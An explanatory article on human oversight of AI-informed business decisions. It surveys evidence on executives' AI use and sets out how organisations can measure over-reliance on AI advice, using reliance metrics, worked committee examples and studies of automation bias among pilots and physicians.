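# Human oversight of AI-informed business decisions: how organisations can test whether decision-makers rely too much on AI

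## How AI advice enters business decisions

Human oversight of AI-informed business decisions means that a manager or executive can understand and question an AI system's advice, then accept, change or reject it. The advice may be a sales forecast, a ranking of suppliers or a written case for buying a competitor. Companies keep a person in this role because AI systems make mistakes and because somebody has to answer for the result. The safeguard weakens when the person over-relies on the advice, which means adopting it more often than the information available to them justifies. To find out whether this is happening, an organisation has to test its decision-makers, and what it can test depends on how the advice reaches them.

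### Who decides, and who knows about the advice

In some settings an AI system makes the decision, such as approving a refund or reordering stock, and no person looks at the individual case. According to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026), nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries surveyed for the software company SAS said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, play a decision-making role in their organisations. That role may be small, and full delegation is rare at the top of companies. In Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), only 1% of the 500 senior executives surveyed expected AI to make certain strategic decisions by itself within one to three years.

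Elsewhere the AI system recommends and a person decides. General Atlantic, an American investment firm, has added a non-voting AI called Ada to its five-person investing committee. Ada analyses 45 years of the firm's deal data, and the chief executive, Bill Ford, can imagine it as a voting member within ten years. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi has given an AI system a non-voting observer's seat on its board. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, by a Financial Times columnist in The Straits Times, gives reasons to doubt that keeping the vote with people fully protects against bad advice. AI systems produce work faster than people can review it, and people tend to trust machines even after a warning. The person with the final say may also become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little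 chance of preventing.

Executives also consult chatbots privately. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, quotes Brian Elliott of the workplace research company Charter on the chief financial officer who puts a marketing colleague's campaign into ChatGPT and then questions her about it. Capgemini Research Institute describes board chairs who have used chatbots to plan scenarios for a strategic investment and to draw up decision options from the board papers before a meeting. The chatbot has no formal advisory role in these cases, and the other people in the room may not know it was used.

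Over-reliance concerns a person's judgement, so it can arise when an official AI system makes recommendations or when an executive privately consults a chatbot, but not when software decides alone. An official system can log each recommendation, and an auditor can compare the log with the minutes to count how often people decided differently. A private conversation is stored only in the executive's account, if the executive kept it, and colleagues hear only an opinion that the executive presents as their own. Nobody can list the decisions that involved a chatbot, so nobody can sample them to check for over-reliance.

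Many executives conceal their use of AI. In a survey of over 1,000 US workers by the software company WalkMe, 53.4% of top executives admitted to hiding their AI habits (Fortune, 2025). Compare the Cloud's *44% of C-Suite Leaders Use AI at Work Without Telling Colleagues* reports a similar poll of European organisations with 50 to 250 employees, conducted for the electronics company Sharp. Employees also often use AI tools that their company has not approved. TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* describes a March 2026 poll of 2,001 UK and US employees, in which 48% used unapproved tools. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* identifies senior employees as the ones driving this use. Fear of embarrassment is part of the explanation. Among executives who preferred not to discuss their AI use in public, 72% told Capgemini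 Research Institute that they worried about their reputation if an AI-influenced decision went wrong. WalkMe, Sharp and TrustedTech all sell technology or services to employers, so there is reason for caution about the exact percentages. The true figures could also be higher, because people who hide their AI use from colleagues may hide it from pollsters too.

### How common executive use is

CMOtech UK reported that the market research agency 3Gem surveyed 200 UK business leaders in the second half of 2025 for Confluent, which sells data-streaming software. According to ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*, 62% said they used AI to make most of their decisions, 46% said they now relied on AI more than on their colleagues' advice, and 70% said they second-guessed their own judgement when it conflicted with the AI's. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?*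 adds that 18% did not use AI at all and 65% thought decision-making had become less collaborative.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. Confluent has a commercial interest in the results, and the same respondents said that real-time data would make them more confident in AI (91%) and that they planned to invest in data streaming (67%). The wording of the headline finding also varies. Confluent's *Quick Thinking 2.0* page says that 62% use AI "to make their decisions", without specifying a majority of those decisions. Even a random sample of 200 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. "Use AI to make a decision" could mean anything from asking for a summary of a report to doing what the chatbot advised.

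The best independent survey suggests much lighter use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with three central banks and Macquarie University to ask nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical week, 28% of the executives did not use AI at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The UK average was 1.4 hours. The British and American panels recruit executives by telephone to confirm who they are, and do not pay them, because paid online surveys of executives attract impostors. By one estimate the paper cites, impostors can make up more than 80% of respondents in such surveys.

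The two surveys do not strictly contradict each other, because one measured hours and the other decisions, and a five-minute question to a chatbot can change a large decision. Still, it seems unlikely that 62% of British leaders were making most of their decisions with AI at around the time when a quarter of British executives used none and the average user spent so little time on it. Confluent's respondents were probably counting any contact with AI along the way. The independent figures are also becoming dated. The share of British executives who used no AI fell from 45% to 25% within 2025, and the researchers planned another survey wave for May to July 2026.

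Trust in AI looks high among people who use it, and it is higher among managers and executives than among other staff. In August 2026 Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI in their jobs. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives trusted AI more than their own judgement, as did 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of staff who manage nobody. Batchelder adds that executives were more likely than workers to say they always or usually check the facts in AI output (81% against 71%), but were also 3.3 times as likely to use output that they doubted. Elliott, who co-wrote the report, thinks executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. A manager who notices a problem and proceeds anyway needs a different remedy from one who never noticed. Peck points out that the survey recorded what executives say about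 their trust, and that only observation or experiment can show whether they follow AI advice on consequential decisions.

Capgemini Research Institute asked 500 executives what they do when AI contradicts them, and 56% said they take the disagreement back to the AI, either by explaining their reasoning or by having it run the analysis again. That may improve the decision, but it also lets the AI assess a challenge to its own advice. Only 17% of these executives used AI as a standard practice at several stages of strategic decisions; another 42% used it for isolated ones. Just 7% actively used AI in all their group meetings, so much of its influence on a committee probably comes from members using it before the meeting.

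### What a committee can learn from its own decisions

An invented company that manufactures industrial pumps illustrates the difficulties. Its investment committee has five members: the chief executive, the finance director and the heads of operations, sales and engineering. They decide about 100 spending proposals a year, such as a new machining line or a warehouse lease. An AI system reads the file for each proposal, recommends approving or rejecting it, forecasts the yearly return and gives a page of reasons. The members receive this advice with the papers, and the AI has no vote. One or two members also put the papers through a chatbot the evening before the meeting and do not mention it.

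The simplest way to judge the AI's advice is by its accuracy, meaning how closely it matches the observed outcome. If the system forecast a return of 14% on the machining line and the line returned 6%, the forecast was eight percentage points too high. Agreement with the committee is easier to measure but is much weaker evidence of good advice. Ada's assessments match those of General Atlantic's team 80 to 90% of the time, according to Capgemini Research Institute. This does not show that either is right, and if committee members see the AI's view before forming their own, high agreement may partly reflect its influence.

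Psychologists call one form of that influence anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their later estimates towards it. Suppose the finance director, working alone, would have put the return on the machining line at 8%. Instead she reads the AI's 14% first, finds reasons to doubt it and settles on 12%. This feels to her like independent judgement because she lowered the figure, but her estimate is closer to the AI's than to the one she would have made alone. Since she never made that estimate, nobody can compare the two. If all five members read the same 14% beforehand, their estimates will cluster, and the committee may mistake this for five independent confirmations. Anchoring does no harm when the first number is good, which is partly why people seldom notice it.

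A forecaster is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If an AI system is calibrated, about nine in ten of the forecasts it gives 90% confidence will turn out right. Readers also infer confidence from style, and a chatbot can mislead them because it can write equally smooth prose whether the evidence is strong or weak. A nervous analyst who has not finished the work usually lets it show. In Gulf News' *AI is entering the boardroom, but can executives trust its advice?*, a Confluent director argued that advice from outdated data may sound as convincing as advice from current data. Confluent sells data software and so has an interest in making this argument, but the point is sound.

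People correct their habits when they find out quickly and clearly that they were wrong. Executives get such feedback on some questions. Yotzov and colleagues compared executives' forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment growth with the actual figures a year later and found that they matched closely. But those are simple quantities that can be checked on a fixed date. The machining line will take years to pay for itself, and by then the committee will have decided several hundred more proposals and the company may have replaced the AI model. The results are also noisy, because economic conditions can make a good project fail or a poor one succeed. And the committee never learns how the proposals it rejected would have turned out.

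Project results give the members little information about their own judgement. Suppose they approve 60 proposals a year and about 65% of approved projects succeed. Even if their judgement stays the same, the success rate will differ by ten percentage points or more between one year and the next more than a quarter of the time, by chance alone. If the members stopped reading the files and the success rate fell by that much, the decline would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

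### Why better advice makes errors harder to catch

A more accurate AI system helps the committee, though by less than one might expect. Suppose the old system gave wrong recommendations on 20 of the 100 proposals. Members saw a bad one every two or three weeks, so they stayed suspicious and caught 15, missing five. A new system is wrong on only four. Members now read 25 files for each error, and each check that finds nothing makes the next feel less worthwhile. If they stop checking altogether, all four errors get through. The AI then makes a fifth as many errors as before, but the company makes only one fewer bad decision. If members had kept catching three errors in four, only one would have got through.

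The errors that remain are also likely to be harder to spot. As models improve, they first stop making gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points. The remaining errors will tend to look reasonable, like a forecast that assumes a contract will be renewed when the head of sales knows it is in trouble. Yves Caseau, Michelin's chief data and information officer, warned Capgemini Research Institute that people who blindly trust a mostly correct system can miss its failures.

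The committee may be justified in accepting nearly all the advice of a system that is right 96 times in 100, since rejecting good advice also costs money. Members should still check the advice because the four errors could be expensive, and one of them may concern the largest proposal of the year. Four errors a year are also too few to show how well the committee catches wrong advice. Members who catch it only half the time would still catch at least three of the four errors in nearly one year out of three, and could reasonably conclude that their oversight was working.

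## What counts as over-reliance and how to measure it

A high acceptance rate does not prove over-reliance, because a committee may be right to accept nearly all of its AI system's advice. Measuring over-reliance means comparing how often a person adopts the AI's answer with how often a sensible person with the same information would. Anyone who records the decisions properly can observe the first rate. The second is harder to determine, and the same manager can appear to rely on AI too much or too little depending on how researchers estimate it.

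### Trust, agreement and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* with the example of a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best choice available, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

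How much people say they trust and rely on AI is only loosely related to how often they follow its recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their trust in and reliance on an AI system with how often each person followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in the ratings accounted for about 18% of the differences in behaviour.

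Agreement with an AI is easy to mistake for reliance on it, because both look the same in a log. General Atlantic's team may match its AI so often simply because the answer is obvious from the accounts. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, point out that an observer cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the AI's. Researchers therefore usually ask participants to answer unaided, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 used a procedure of this kind.

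### The four outcomes of a disagreement

If the person and the AI give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. The person then either switches to the AI's answer or keeps their own, which makes four possible outcomes. Schemmer and colleagues named them as follows.

| Person's own answer | AI's answer | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
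| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |

They built two rates on these outcomes:

- Relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ all cases in which only the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance = own answers correctly kept ÷ all cases in which only the person was right

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on each.

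Suppose a manager on the pump company's committee writes down a yes or no on each of 100 proposals, reads the AI's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. Suppose also that someone later learns the right answer to all 100, which would never happen on a real committee.

| Before the manager sees the advice | Proposals | Manager switches to the AI's answer | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
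| Both right | 60 | – | 60 |
| Only the manager right | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Both wrong | 10 | – | 0 |

Alone, the manager would have been right 70 times and the AI 80 times. With the advice, the manager is right 80 times, the same as the AI alone. Relative AI reliance is 17/20, or 85%. Relative self-reliance is 3/10, or 30%.

Neither rate means much by itself. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse. It is more useful to compare how often a person switches when the AI is right with how often they switch when it is wrong. This manager's figures are 85% and 70%, which is only slightly better at accepting good advice than bad. Someone who switched on 24 of the 30 disagreements, chosen at random, would do at least as well about three times in ten.

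The same comparison changes how we should interpret published results. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Participants who received no explanations kept 71.9% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But these participants gave up 28.1% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and 29.6% of their wrong answers when it was right. Switching about equally often in both situations looks more like a habit of sticking with the first answer than an ability to recognise wrong advice. Other participants saw the words that had weighed most in the AI's prediction. They gave up 30.6% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and 38.9% of their wrong answers when it was right, so they were modestly better at telling good advice from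 bad.

In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people used two AI tools to help decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One tool had learned from data in which dengue was heavily over-represented. With that tool, participants adopted the AI's answer in only 12% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. They kept 75% of their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong, which could look like healthy caution on its own, but they still gave up right answers at about twice the rate of wrong ones.

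Researchers have not settled on one measure. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten used an older method that counts over-reliance whenever the final decision matches wrong advice, regardless of the person's first answer. For the pump company's manager, the older method gives an over-reliance rate of 85%, or 17 of the AI's 20 errors, because it includes the ten proposals that the manager would have got wrong without AI. The approach of Schemmer and colleagues excludes those ten and gives a rate of 70%, or 7 out of 10. A company that compares its own result with a published figure needs to know which method produced that figure.

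Leaving out the agreements also has a drawback, because an AI that confirms a mistake can make the person surer of it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with the help of more than one AI system. Overall, the teams failed to take up correct advice in only 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped them, but this rose to 64.5% when one AI had confirmed the team's wrong answer. In the committee's case, both of the newer rates exclude the ten proposals on which the manager and the AI were both wrong, although these account for half of the manager's 20 final mistakes. Raees and Papangelis describe a third approach that counts such cases, but only two of the 22 studies had used it.

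### Why accepting wrong advice can be reasonable

Each of these measures depends on how the decision turned out. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this confuses bad judgement with bad luck. If advice of a certain kind is right nine times in ten, and nothing in the file distinguishes the tenth case, a careful person will follow the advice all ten times and be wrong once. Counting that error as over-reliance blames the person for lacking information that nobody had.

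Grading by outcome can also lead to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the AI more often. Yet researchers who sort the mistakes often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that the same people followed the AI too much.

Guo and colleagues therefore start from a count that does not depend on who was right. They define the reliance level as:

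reliance level = Pr[final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer]

The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. The pump company's manager did so in 24 of 30 disagreements, so the manager's reliance level is 0.8. Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker who has the same case file and the same two answers, knows how often each side is right in cases of this kind, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. This imaginary person's reliance level is the appropriate one. A higher level is over-reliance, and a lower level is under-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, had already argued for a similar distinction between grading reliance by its outcome and grading the strategy behind it.

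"Expected payoff" matters because mistakes differ in cost. Suppose a manager would reject a proposal, the AI recommends approving it, and the AI is right in two-thirds of such disagreements. If a good project earns £1 million and a bad one loses £3 million, approving has an expected value of (2/3 × £1 million) − (1/3 × £3 million), a loss of about £0.33 million. A rational manager would therefore reject the proposal even though the AI is probably right. A manager who always sided with whoever was more likely to be right would over-rely on the AI in cases like this, and counting right and wrong answers would not reveal it.

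### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

A person can lose value by conceding too many or too few disagreements, and also by conceding the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues separate these with four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies: always following the AI or always following one's own judgement. For the manager it is 80.
- The benchmark is the score of the rational decision-maker, who chooses case by case.
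- The constrained benchmark is the best score available to someone who must concede as many disagreements as the real person did, but who chooses them as well as the information allows.
- The actual score is what the real person achieved, here 80.

Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark. Discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the benchmark minus the baseline, which is the most a person and an AI can gain by working together.

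Suppose first that the case files contained enough evidence to tell who was right in every disagreement. A rational decision-maker would concede the 20 disagreements in which the AI was right, for a reliance level of 0.67 and a score of 90. The manager over-relies, with a level of 0.8. A rational decision-maker obliged to concede 24 disagreements would concede those 20 and four others, and score 86. The reliance loss is (90 − 86) ÷ (90 − 80) = 0.4 and the discrimination loss is (86 − 80) ÷ (90 − 80) = 0.6, so most of the lost score comes from conceding the wrong disagreements.

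Now suppose the files gave no clue to which side was right. The AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so the rational decision-maker always sides with it, with a reliance level of 1. The manager, who conceded 24, now under-relies. The best policy scores 80, the same as the baseline, so working together gains nothing. The two losses are undefined because their formulas would divide by zero. Someone who conceded 24 disagreements without a clue could expect to score 78, so the manager's 80 would be luck.

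Real files usually lie between these extremes. Suppose that 12 of the 30 disagreements concerned customers the manager knew personally, and that the manager was right in eight of those. In the other 18, the AI was right 16 times. A rational person who knew this pattern would keep their own answer on the 12 and accept the AI's on the 18, giving a reliance level of 0.6 and a score of 84. They would accept two wrong recommendations and reject four right ones, but none of these six errors would be a failure of judgement. Compared with this person, the manager over-relies, and the reliance loss and discrimination loss are each 0.5.

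The distinction affects what an organisation should do next. If managers defer to the AI too often when they disagree with it, telling them how often it is wrong may help. If they defer in the wrong cases, a general warning will mostly make them reject good advice along with bad, and they need help recognising the cases in which the AI tends to fail. Guo and colleagues add that a remedy for one kind of loss will probably affect the other too.

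They tried the method on data from three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given participants questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as the participants. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that AI explanations made people over-rely. The reanalysis confirmed that participants gave in to the AI in more disagreements than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept lowered it far more. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than people who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

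Newer studies still tend to judge reliance by outcome, though some researchers are careful about what they conclude from it. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be chance. Explanations still raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations changed how often they followed the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

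### When the AI is far better than the person

Guo and colleagues' definition has an uncomfortable consequence when the AI is much more accurate than the person overseeing it. One example is MAI-DxO, a medical diagnostic system that starts from a patient's first complaint, asks questions and orders tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced the system's results in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

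Suppose one of these physicians saw the system's diagnosis for each difficult case. If the errors the physician would make alone were independent of the system's, only the physician would be right in about 6% of cases, and only the system in about 53%. A physician who corrected the system in all of the 6% would raise the score from 83% to 89%, but rejecting the system's correct diagnosis in one in nine of the 53% would cancel that gain. The real room for improvement is probably smaller, because cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for the physician too.

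So a physician who cannot recognise the system's errors should accept every diagnosis it makes. This physician does not over-rely by the definition of Guo and colleagues, but has a relative self-reliance of zero, the worst possible score, on the measure of Schemmer and colleagues. The definition of Guo and colleagues is more sensible here, because an organisation that punished the physician for accepting wrong diagnoses would encourage worse medicine.

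A physician using a system that is right 83% of the time on average should still look at the patient, because the appropriate level of reliance depends on all the information available in each case. If the patient mentions a recent trip abroad that nobody entered into the system, and the physician ignores it, accepting the diagnosis is over-reliance even if the system is usually right. However, the theory's imaginary rational decision-maker reads the whole file perfectly and without effort, while a real physician has 20 other patients. An organisation has to decide how much checking is worthwhile before it can say what information a person should have used.

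The figures also need careful interpretation. The cases were simulations, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, citing TechCrunch, notes that the physicians worked individually, while specialists or medical teams usually handle cases this hard. A hospital would need to compare the system with the people who would actually make the decision, on its own patients. A company is in a weaker position, because nobody has a collection of 304 acquisitions with confirmed right answers on which to compare executives with an AI.

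If the AI is better in every recognisable type of case, the person adds nothing to accuracy, and Fok and Weld ask whether the AI should then operate alone. An organisation may still want someone who can answer for the decision or stop the system if it breaks down. Those jobs are separate from improving individual decisions, and a low override rate would not show that the person was doing them badly.

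### What an organisation has to record

To calculate a reliance level, an organisation needs, for each case, the person's unaided judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision. If it also knows the right answer, it can calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two rates. For reliance loss and discrimination loss, it also needs the case file as it stood on the day of the decision and a value for each kind of right and wrong decision. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study in which 200 people each judge 20 cases twice, once alone and once with AI advice, which yields 4,000 complete records.

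Companies usually lack the unaided judgement. At the pump company, members receive the AI's recommendation with the papers, so they never form one. A commit-first rule, under which people write down their own answer before they see the advice, would supply it. Even then the answer may not be fully independent, because a member may already have put the papers through a chatbot. Long use of a system can also change how people think without it. In the disease experiment, participants who worked with the tool biased towards dengue became gradually more likely to diagnose dengue before they had seen its advice on each patient. Von Felten and colleagues added this analysis after registering their plan, and the sample was small, but the effect would make a biased AI look better over time, because people's own answers would match its advice more often.

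The appropriate level of reliance is harder to estimate, because nobody can directly observe the probability that the AI was right in a given case. A practical method is to group similar cases and see whether the AI or the decision-maker was usually right in each group, as in the example of the customers whom the manager knew. If the groups are too fine, each proposal is its own group and hindsight makes every error look foreseeable, as in the first calculation above, where the ideal reliance level was 0.67. If the groups are too coarse, the organisation overlooks clues that a good manager would have used. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate both a generous and a cautious estimate, and an organisation should do the same before it tells anyone that they over-rely on AI.

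Small samples also make these measures imprecise. The manager's relative self-reliance of 30% is based on only ten proposals, and three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The reliance level is a little more precise because it uses all 30 disagreements, but its range is still roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Pooling the five members would give more answers, but all five would be responding to the same few AI errors.

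Pooling results also hides differences between people. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic problems with AI advice and found that those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI significantly less than others. Some participants then saw their mistakes, with the correct answers and an explanation. They became better judges of their own ability, but those who had previously underestimated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately and did worse on the task, perhaps because they now thought they were better than the AI. A committee with a good average could include one member who accepts all of the AI's advice and another who accepts none, and the same training could help one and harm the other.

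The method of Guo and colleagues covers only choices between two answers, but many business judgements are numbers. The finance director in the earlier example would have forecast a return of 8% on her own, but settled on 12% after seeing the AI's forecast of 14%. Researchers who study forecasts use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their original forecast and the advice. Hers is (12 − 8) ÷ (14 − 8), or about 0.67. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate she and the AI have been. If their forecasts are independent, neither is systematically high or low, and the AI's errors are typically half the size of hers, the most accurate weighted average gives the AI a weight of 0.8, so she moved too little. If their errors are equally large, the best weight is 0.5 and she moved too far.

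### When nobody knows the right answer

A company that measures over-reliance only from project results will miss the cases in which a manager wanted to approve a good proposal but gave way to an AI that recommended rejecting it. Those projects never happen, so there are no results to check. The company will find only the cases in which a manager gave way to a wrong recommendation to approve, because those failures eventually appear in the accounts. It can recover a little of the missing evidence by following up rejected proposals that another company or another of its own sites carried out.

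An organisation can always calculate the reliance level, even without knowing which decisions were right, and look for patterns that make no sense. If members concede 80% of disagreements to the AI on routine equipment renewals, that may be reasonable, since the AI has many similar cases to draw on. If they also concede 80% on entering a country where the company has never traded, they are probably not adjusting for how much relevant evidence the AI could draw on. This pattern is a reason to investigate, but not proof of over-reliance.

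Even when a decision has no single right answer, some of the claims behind it can often be checked. The AI's reasons for the machining line might include the expiry date of a contract, the price of a competitor's pump and a forecast of next year's orders. Somebody can check the first two immediately and the third in twelve months. If decision-makers repeatedly accept recommendations based on a wrong contract date when the correct date is in the same papers, they are over-relying on the AI, whatever the line eventually earns.

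An organisation can also use cases where it already knows the right answer. It can plant an error in the advice, or give members old proposals with the names removed and ask them to decide again. However, members may recognise old proposals, and most of these will be projects that somebody once thought worth approving. Alternatively, the organisation can treat the verdict of independent reviewers as the right answer. But reviewers can share the committee's blind spots, and strictly speaking the test then measures how far the committee departs from the reviewers.

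Some decisions have no right answer, such as whether to keep a loss-making factory open for the sake of the town around it. Raees and Papangelis note that nearly all existing measures come from tasks with a fixed correct answer, and that researchers have barely studied suitable measures for generative AI. If a chatbot recommends closing the factory, a company can test whether managers notice errors in its figures on costs and redundancy payments, but there is no correct weighting of profit against jobs to test them on. A manager who adopts the chatbot's weighting without noticing it has handed over part of the decision, and an accuracy score will not show this. Before managers open the chatbot, the company can at least ask them to write down how they would weigh profit against jobs, and later compare that with the reasons they give to the board.

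## Automation bias in professional work

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied why trained professionals accept wrong answers from automated systems despite having contrary evidence, a tendency called automation bias. A reliance level shows how often a person defers to an AI, but not why. Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from aviation and medicine, where people can usually establish the right answer, so a company has to judge how far the findings apply to its own decisions.

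### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the system missed

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation, or the absence of an alarm, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice without comparing it with other evidence, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

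The pump company's committee would make an error of commission if it approved the machining line because of the AI's forecast, even though the papers showed that the main customer was leaving. It would make an error of omission if the AI's list of risks for a warehouse lease left out a clause allowing the landlord to double the rent, and nobody read the lease because the list looked complete. Errors of omission are harder to study, and most experiments below concern wrong advice.

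The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in their research on aviation. With Mark Burdick, they gave students a simulated flying task in which some had an automated aid that was usually right. These students missed events that the aid failed to announce, which students without the aid usually noticed. They also followed wrong prompts that contradicted reliable gauges in front of them. *Black Box Warning*, a medical article about chatbots, quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. It also describes a study of heart tracings in which clinicians did not correct a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in about a quarter of cases.

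Automation bias is closely related to complacency. A complacent person expects a system to work and stops watching it, whereas a person with automation bias uses its output as the answer to a question. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments and found that researchers still disagree about whether to separate them. An organisation can detect complacency by checking whether committee members open the files, but a member who reads every page can still show automation bias, because the AI's conclusion may determine which pages seem important.

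Being misinformed also differs from automation bias. An accountant who takes a wrong exchange rate from a normally reliable system, and has no other source, has made a mistake but has not necessarily shown bias. As with the rational decision-maker in the previous section, the test is what the person could have known. Researchers therefore need to show that people neglected evidence they could have used. They also need to compare the AI with a human adviser who makes the same errors, to show that automation was the cause.

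### Physicians given wrong ChatGPT advice

The most direct test with a modern chatbot lacked that comparison. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 registered doctors who took part had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical references. Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers added deliberate errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

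Three physicians graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

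The averages understate the effect of each error, because the second group also received sound advice on three cases. If those doctors matched the first group on those cases, they scored an average of about 28 points lower than the first group on the other three.

The training did not fully protect the doctors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The sample was small, and the doctors diagnosed written cases rather than patients. Errors were also far more common than in a system that a hospital would knowingly adopt. That could make the trial's estimate too low, since doctors who see three bad recommendations in an afternoon are more likely to become suspicious than doctors who see one a month.

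The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial with 50 American physicians, in which those who used only conventional references had a median score of 74%. If the Pakistani doctors would also have scored about 74% alone, the group with planted errors did about as well overall as it would have done without ChatGPT, because help on three cases made up for harm on the other three. But the results are also consistent with the doctors scoring about 85% alone, in which case the sound advice added nothing and the whole gap was harm.

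### Whether a colleague's error would do the same

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, raised a more basic objection. Wrong information from a colleague also misleads doctors, so the trial may have shown only that bad information leads to bad diagnoses. The trial had no group of doctors who received the same errors from a person, so it could not show that automation caused the effect.

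An earlier experiment came close to making that comparison. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that an experienced radiologist had given it.

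Radiologists and other physicians both did much worse when the advice was inaccurate. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to their diagnoses, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it about as often. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was inaccurate.

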